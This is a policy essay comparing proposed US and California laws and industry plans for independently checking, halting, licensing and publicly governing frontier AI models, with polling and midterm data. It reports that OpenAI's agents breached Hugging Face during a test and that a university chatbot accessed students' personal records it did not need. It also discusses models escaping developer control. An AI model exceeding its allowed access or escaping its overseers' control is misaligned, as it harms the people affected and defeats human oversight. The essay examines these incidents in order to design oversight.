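A defender of the companies can reply that governments are more dangerous. Austin reports that in September President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Days after the White House accord, Trump appointed FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson to a group that manages the government's relationship with the companies Ferguson is investigating. The export directive against Anthropic also gave officials a great deal of discretion.

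Public control might end up returning these decisions to the companies, because companies can capture a government. Guirado says the AI industry is spending heavily to support friendly candidates and block state laws. Having several private developers that can refuse a president's demands provides some safety, and putting every frontier model under one politician's control could be worse than the present arrangement.

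Pettit would accept much of this, because he worries about domination by the state as well as by private parties. The reply is a strong argument against giving these decisions to whoever is in office, but a weaker one against giving them to a public body that has to follow published rules, give reasons, and answer to courts and a legislature. One can fairly ask whether the United States could set up such a body soon and keep it independent.

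### The next chief executive

The fourth argument is that people need protection they can rely on, and a company's voluntary restraint lasts only as long as its leaders want it to. So even a perfect record under the current chief executive doesn't give people adequate protection.

A company can drop a safety commitment without changing its leader. Dario Amodei led Anthropic both when it promised to pause and when it dropped that promise. Ramos reports that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind this year to concentrate on wider questions of AI governance. His successor takes over a framework that leaves the company a lot of discretion.

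Governments also change their minds. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and the White House removed the head of its AI testing centre after four days. A statute is harder to change, and opponents of a change usually get some warning and a chance to organise before the vote. Anthropic could drop its promise without anyone outside the company voting on it.

The slowness of legislation is also a drawback. Anthropic revises its framework often, and some revisions were probably improvements that a legislature would have taken years to make. So the argument supports putting a minimum standard into law and keeping the technical details easier to change.

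A company can also bind its future leaders to some extent. Whoever runs OpenAI next will inherit the conditions that Delaware and California set when it reorganised. This is an exception to the argument, but it exists because two public officials had the power to demand those conditions.

Company leaders don't usually claim a right to the final say, and Amodei accepts that governments should be able to overrule them. Their main defence is that somebody has to decide now, and Anthropic fears that pausing on its own would only help less careful rivals. That may justify continuing to develop these models until better laws are passed, but it gives companies no reason to resist those laws.

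### Three complaints that need different remedies

Guirado complains that no independent body evaluated Mythos, that no regulator got advance notice, and that Anthropic decided alone how to deal with the danger. Critics often make these complaints together, but they are separate, and a reform can address one without addressing the others.

| Complaint | What would answer it | What would still be missing |
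| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody independent checks the companies | Evaluators or auditors with full access, whom the company doesn't choose and can't silence | The company could ignore a bad report |
| No public authority can stop them | A legal power to suspend work on a model, with published reasons and a right of appeal | Officials might lack good evidence, or invent the standard as they go |
| The public has no say over acceptable risk | A limit set by a legislature, or by an agency that consults the public and answers to the legislature | Somebody would still have to measure the risk and enforce the limit |

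METR's work at Anthropic answers much of the first complaint, although Anthropic invited METR in. It does not address the second. The export directive showed that the American government could stop a model, at least when the company cooperated, but neither independent evaluators nor the public helped set the standard.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint standards body to coordinate testing and incident reports, which might improve the checking. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that self-regulation works for brokers because a government agency supervises it, but the AI body has no such supervisor.

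Some bills address more than one complaint. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The audits would address the first complaint, and the power to suspend use would address the second. The bill would do less about the third, since the public would have little say over risks that fall short of an imminent catastrophe.

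The third complaint is the hardest to answer because it combines a technical question with a moral one. How likely a model is to cause harm is a question for specialists, but whether to accept that risk is a moral question. When Altman says the world should accept some bad things, he is answering the moral question, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make him better at answering it than a nurse or a truck driver.

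The public could also make these decisions badly. Voters might panic after an incident and ban useful research, or accept too much danger to beat China. They elected a president who opposes slowing down. Democracies normally correct bad choices at the next election, but they couldn't undo a catastrophe that way.

This is a serious objection to deciding technical questions by popular vote. It is a weaker defence of the companies, because they can also make irreversible mistakes and voters can't remove their executives. Elected bodies could reasonably decide how much risk to tolerate and leave specialists to measure it. Even then, not everyone at risk would have a say, because an American majority can't consent on behalf of Australians.

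### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans don't want the companies to be in charge alone, though poll results depend heavily on the question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether AI companies should "develop and follow their own safety standards" and judge their own compliance, or whether the federal government should set the standards and judge compliance. Sixty-two percent chose the government, 24 percent chose the companies, and 14 percent were unsure. In the same survey, 65 percent preferred a required safety review before release and 22 percent preferred a voluntary one. The sample came from opt-in online panels, and the pollster reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

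A December 2025 poll found about as much support for government oversight of AI as the June survey, but voters disagreed about which part of government should do it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the views of 1,001 registered voters, selected at random from a national voter file. The technology industry itself was the most popular single answer, at 28 percent, followed by state governments at 26 percent, Congress at 24 percent and the president at 11 percent. The three government answers add up to 61 percent, compared with 62 percent in the June survey.

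When CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September, the most common answer was that companies and government should manage AI together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves.

People can want the government to act on AI without trusting it. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

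Answers vary most on questions about slowing or stopping AI. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll on a pause. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, gives Quinnipiac University figures. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares several ways of asking about a ban.

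| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal | Whether to pause AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist | 63% in favour |
| Quinnipiac | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% and 17% |
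| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or required safeguards | 21% and 66% |

Support for stopping ranges from 21 to 63 percent, but the public isn't necessarily confused. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred safeguards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and safeguards to no regulation (by 78 percent to 8), so the majority choices form a consistent ranking. Many people seem to choose a ban only when the alternative is no rules at all. Anyone who quotes the 63 percent should also say which other options people had.

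Some of the institute's questions are leading. The institute asked people whether they agreed both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure to address it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but someone who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to act had no good way to answer. The 86 percent who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" didn't have to consider what it would cost or who would control it.

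### The midterm vote

In an NBC News exit poll from the elections of 3 November, cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent of voters said that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the combined 56 percent as referring to "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter could dislike a noisy data centre nearby without having any view on how OpenAI tests its models.

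CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have often shared a single exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation. When voters had to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026).

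Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, just over half of them in Ohio. The Free Press Journal reports that they sided against the industry in all but one, though some counts were not final and other trackers had different totals. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes data centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Cato, which favours free markets, thinks local communities should make such decisions but opposes a national ban.

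In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed having a data centre in their community, its researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. The midterm vote is good evidence that the AI industry has become a political liability, but little evidence of who voters think should contain its models.

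### What opinion can show about legitimacy

An institution is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept its authority, which is what polls measure, and in the moral sense if it has a right to that authority.

The polls are evidence against the claim that the public has accepted the companies' judgement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. High usage doesn't prove acceptance, because someone can pay for a chatbot and still object to the risks its developer takes. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, but 57 percent said it was bad for society.

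Polls can't establish moral legitimacy by themselves. If most Americans came to trust Anthropic next year, those who didn't would still be at risk and have no way to contest its decisions. A court keeps its right to rule even when a ruling is unpopular. These surveys also leave out everyone outside the United States.

These questions also don't measure how much risk people would accept, which a legislature would need to know to set a limit. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe but refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance.

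## What forms of public control have been proposed?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want the government to set safety standards for AI companies, but that doesn't settle what powers the government should have. Lawmakers, companies and outside experts have proposed making developers disclose more, having independent bodies check them, letting officials stop a dangerous model, licensing companies, and giving the public a direct say. Most plans combine several of these powers, and none was law at the start of December 2026.

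| Plan | Who proposed it | Main new powers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Testing before broad use, emergency orders | Outline of 19 November, no bill text yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Licensed verifiers, suspension orders | Introduced in July, and Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Registered evaluators, a halt by court order | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |
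| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Shutdown orders | Introduced on 23 July, still in committee |
| Hazard levels | Senator Kelly | Federal examiners inside companies | Framework |
| National AI Charter Act | Representative Jayapal | Licensing | Framework of 1 October, not introduced |
| California expert report | A panel convened by Governor Newsom | Licensed auditors, state shutdown orders | Recommendations of 18 November |

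The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, unless it passes them first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would need roughly 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Republicans helped write three of these plans (Maloy, Obernolte and Moran), which may matter more to their passage than any single clause.

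### Mandatory disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report some incidents. The SAFE AI Act would create similar duties nationwide. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They are still taking advice on the text.

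Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, described in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer's safety framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce, whereas California lets the company decide what to promise. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

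In exchange, the July version would stop states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. It targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors.

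Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revised bill would add penalties relating to near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Anna August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) gives an example from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot had begun opening students' personal records, which it didn't need in order to answer their questions. Engineers fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it, so nobody else would have known about it if the university hadn't hired her.

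The California panel wants to cut the state's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face. If that alert had counted as reportable, a 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 29 June, 12 days before the breach began, while a 15-day deadline would have let the company wait until 12 July, the day after it began. An official would still have had to understand the report and act on it, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do with the alert.

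The panel would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A sudden rise in this figure would give a regulator a reason to ask about models it hadn't heard of.

### Independent checks

The plans disagree most about who should choose the checker.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire a private verifier licensed by the government. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but each developer would still choose its own verifier.

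The bill would also require the verifier to assess whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That includes judging how much risk is acceptable, a moral question that a private firm has no special right to answer for the public. The under secretary could limit the problem by writing precise minimum requirements.

Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the SAFE AI Act would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Developers could no longer choose a friendly tester, and the check would come before hundreds of engineers depended on the model.

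California may do something similar. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told the state's senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR takes no money from those companies, so paying auditors differently wouldn't fully remove the pressure.

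California has already enacted part of what the panel proposes. In September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on private verifiers and auditors mentioned earlier, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel would mainly add a requirement for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Kelly's plan would use federal employees. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) has two main parts:

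1. Within six months, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
2. A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models, and check that the safeguards match the level.

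The examiners would look only at national security, not at content moderation or business decisions. The framework compares them to the Pentagon staff who monitor production inside weapons factories. Under its military AI section, companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties and liability for the harm.

A more basic problem is that nobody yet knows how to do some of these checks. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The same objection applies to most of the proposals in this section. It is a good reason to fund research into these methods and phase in the requirements, but not to wait for perfect methods, since companies already rely on imperfect ones when they release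 models.

### Authority to stop a model

A company can stop its own model within minutes, but it is harder to make an unwilling company do so, or to keep it from restarting the model before anyone else has checked the repairs.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most complete procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary assessment, normally with notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without either in an emergency. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

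These rules would correct much of what went wrong with the June export directive against Anthropic. Each order would state its reasons and what the company had to do to get it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. But the power to issue orders would belong to the commerce secretary, whose office issued the June directive.

That experience may help explain Anthropic's draft bill, which would require a judge's approval before the government could halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could seek that approval, from a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

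This is a high bar, but its numbers are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The bigger difference is that the government would need a court order before it could act. That requirement is a useful protection against a president who wants to punish a company. In an emergency, though, officials might have only a few hours to gather evidence held by the company.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold also counts only the damage from a single incident, so a model likely to cause 100 separate incidents of $20 million each would stay below it, despite $2 billion in total damage. No AI incident disclosed so far is known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. The powers could still be useful because both bills concern risk rather than past harm, but officials would have to persuade others that something unprecedented was about to occur.

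The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a model caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or after a loss of control. The department would first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also addresses the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and mentions switching to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which is sensible if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

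Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably wouldn't cover that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and one of the models was never meant for release.

### One internal model under seven plans

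Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. We can compare the plans on this point using the company from the discussion of existing law, which has $20 billion in revenue and 400 engineers using a model it never releases. Suppose it has also spent $10 billion on AI development in three years. At 9 am on a Monday, an outside evaluator concludes that the model is escaping the company's control and could shut down several hospitals' computer systems. The company disagrees and keeps using the model.

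| Plan | Who could halt it? | On what evidence? | How quickly? | What appeal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | Timing still to be worked out, but testers would check the model before broad internal use | The sponsors promise due process |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary | A preliminary assessment of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | At once in an emergency | A fast hearing, then federal courts |
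| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk above the $1 billion or 50-casualty bar, from one of three causes | When the judge rules | The company can argue its case in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Kelly's hazard levels | No power to halt stated | Examiners could find that safeguards don't match the hazard level | Not applicable | Not applicable |
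| Jayapal's charters | Federal safety inspectors | Not specified | By direct order | Not specified |
| California report | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | At once | A court challenge, with a possible temporary injunction |

The California entry comes from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate the incident. For now, California has to wait until harm has occurred and then go to court, as Attorney General Rob Bonta did the week the article was published, when he sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents.

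Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has up to 72 hours to tell the government. In this example, officials might not hear until 9 am on Thursday. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face in 13 hours. An evaluator could report sooner, but a law meant for emergencies should probably require same-day notice.

Even an immediate order takes effect only after someone has noticed the danger and persuaded an official to act. Government powers are therefore better suited to keeping a company from continuing or restarting dangerous work than to stopping a model as it escapes. The company still needs its own stop control, and the California panel would make developers prove that theirs works.

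### Slowing the next generation

Some proposals would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, describes the speed limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to improve the abilities of future ones. Regulators could extend the waiting period. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

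If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the cycle could run at most about four times a year, however fast training became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 cycles. Training currently takes too long for either rate to be realistic, but the limit is meant for a time when training is faster.

Amodei's essay seems to go further than Anthropic's draft bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says his plan would let the government block models that testing finds unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. It is unclear whether Anthropic would still want a judge to approve each halt.

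The California panel would let the state cap the use of AI to design AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would leave companies less room to negotiate, but someone would still have to decide before a model is built whether it would be too powerful, which requires the same uncertain tests as the other plans.

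### Licensing

A licence reverses the default. Officials don't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because the company can't operate until it has permission.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the broadest licensing plan. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. A new federal authority would approve smaller companies. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

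Many of the other conditions have little to do with containment. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also need permission to use copyrighted work and would have to bargain with unions. These may be good ideas, but they would give the safety measures many more opponents. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", and asking Congress to approve each large one would invite lobbying over every charter.

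The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, is narrower. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The developer would not necessarily have to pass the tests, so the programme is closer to a compulsory examination than a licence. Within 360 days, officials would recommend a permanent system to Congress. The options would include licensing and even nationalisation, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

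### Ball's case for private verification

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes both licensing and nationalisation. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, a response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, he argues that a government takeover would cut frontier AI off from foreign talent and private capital. Foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, he says, and a secret government project might not be able to employ them. He adds that taxpayers would have to pay for enormous data centres that many of them dislike.

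The best argument for nationalisation is that a public owner wouldn't need to profit from releasing models quickly and would answer to voters. But it could still face pressure to beat China, and it would hold both the models and the power to restrain their use. Ball's practical objections have looked stronger since June, when an export directive cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

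Ball argues against licensing. He says that AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle, and that a licensing body would concentrate too much power and attract pressure from the industry and its opponents. His point about scope applies well to Jayapal's plan, but less to a licence limited to a few catastrophic risks, such as the three on Kelly's scale. His worry about political pressure is harder to answer, because any official who can refuse a licence can use the threat of refusal to win favours.

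Instead, he would make transparency about the most serious risks a national standard, fund government testing, and create a network of private organisations to verify companies' claims about their safeguards. He cites METR and Apollo Research as early examples. Private verifiers can hire specialists faster than a government can, and having several makes it harder for one politician to control them all.

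In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed making the government the main examiner of frontier AI. It argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for this work doesn't exist yet. Developers would at first choose from accredited verifiers, and in the final phase the government would assign one for each kind of risk.

Ball's verifiers would also share the main weakness of Illinois's audits, because confirming a company's claims doesn't show that its safeguards are good enough. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Private verification would work better with those standards.

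### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, is associated with a plan for the industry to set standards through its own body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already building such a body.

The companies know the technology and could revise a standard in weeks. They might also tell each other details about a near miss that they wouldn't publish. But if they write the rules together, they can choose rules they all already meet, or rules a smaller rival can't afford to follow.

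FINRA, the American stockbrokers' body on which the proposal is based, has powers that a voluntary association lacks. Most brokers who deal with the public must join, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. If an AI developer could leave its standards body after an unfavourable ruling, the body would have little power over the company that most needed restraining. Congress could prevent this by making membership compulsory and putting an agency in charge, but it would then have to create most of the public authority that the industry body was meant to make unnecessary.

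### Banks, laboratories and reactors

Kelly's framework borrows from bank supervision, biosafety and nuclear safety. Each has a weakness worth avoiding as well as a strength worth copying.

Resident bank examiners have access and the backing of regulators who can give orders, but they can still fail if they act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings about the bank. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Kelly's plan should therefore set deadlines for repairs and say what happens when a company misses one.

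Biosafety levels sort laboratory work into four classes, each with required equipment and practices. Scientists decide the level before they begin, and critics of internal deployment want the same for AI. But the American biosafety manual is guidance, enforced mainly through conditions on research grants and separate laws on the most dangerous pathogens. An AI scale would need a law behind it, because the leading developers don't depend on government grants. Biologists usually know a good deal about a microbe before they order it, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. So an AI model would need a provisional level based on its expected abilities, and further tests during training.

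Nuclear licensing puts the burden of proof on the operator, and people who live near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing. Its history also shows why a regulator shouldn't promote the industry it regulates. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it up in 1974. The federal AI testing centre has a similar problem because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

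Licensing each AI model the way nuclear reactors are licensed would be too slow. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Each version would be out of date before its licence was granted, so it makes more sense to license the developer and its training facilities, then inspect new models as they appear.

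Kornbluh suggests that Congress could also deal with slow agencies by writing default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. The agency would also need money. She points out that the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs, about 210 times the AI testing centre's budget.

However, an independent agency might not stay independent. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most such agencies at will. More of the protection would therefore have to come from courts, fixed duties in the statute and enforcement by state attorneys general.

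### Asking the public

Elected bodies would hold most of these powers, so voters would have only indirect influence. A few proposals would give the public a more direct role. Jayapal would reserve seats on company boards for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Both could question executives and vote, but the other board members could outvote them. The FRONTIER Act's rules would go through public comment, which requires an agency to consider objections but not to accept them.

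Californians have also proposed a law by petition. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes an initiative to create a seven-member AI Safety Commission. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and the Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could delay some expansions and issue emergency orders. If voters passed the initiative, it would bind companies without the legislature's agreement. It doesn't seem to have reached the November ballot, since the Cato Institute described measures on data centres as the closest AI came to a direct vote.

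Companies have run their own consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the experiments weren't meant to bind its decisions. Both projects produced useful research, but the companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. The questions covered how a chatbot should behave but left out when a company should pause training or release a dangerous model.

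A citizens' assembly is a more independent option. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024 with 60 people. Its recommendations weren't binding, and European negotiators had already agreed on the main text of the AI Act. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because parliament took up its recommendation and called a referendum in 2018. Voters then changed the constitution, which the assembly couldn't have done alone.

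Polls don't show how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for how much benefit. A citizens' assembly would suit that question, because participants could hear from both a cancer patient and a security researcher before choosing. A legislature could give the result some force by promising in advance to vote on the recommended limit by a fixed date.

### What each proposal would supply

The table below applies the main parts of Bovens's definition of accountability and a separate test of whether authority comes from voters. Officials who answer to elected politicians count as having that authority.

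| Proposal | Explanation | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences | Authority from voters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frameworks and incident reports | Government-assigned testers | Before release or broad internal use | Penalties, liability and emergency orders | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frameworks, audits and reports on internal risk | Licensed verifiers | Verifiers, then the commerce secretary | Daily fines and suspension | Yes, though verifiers are private |
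| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety plans and reports | Registered evaluators | Evaluators, then a judge | A halt above a high bar | Yes, through the Commerce Department and the courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports | Little | Homeland Security, after an incident | Fines and shutdown | Yes |
| Kelly's hazard levels | Records open to examiners | Federal examiners | Against a public hazard scale | Liability in military AI, but no stated power to halt | Yes |
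| Jayapal's charters | Quarterly certifications | Inspectors and testers | Before release and at each renewal | Refusal of a charter, and shutdown | Yes, directly from Congress for large companies |
| California report | Incident reports and data on automation | Licensed auditors | Against state standards | Shutdown and limits on self-improvement | Yes, in one state |
| Ball's private verification | Public safety claims | Private verifiers | Whether claims are true | Mainly reputation | Only for the transparency rules |
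| Industry standards body | Reports shared among members | If members agree | By members | Whatever members accept | No |
| Citizens' assembly | From those who agree to appear | Participants | Recommendations | None by itself | Only if an elected body or referendum adopts the result |
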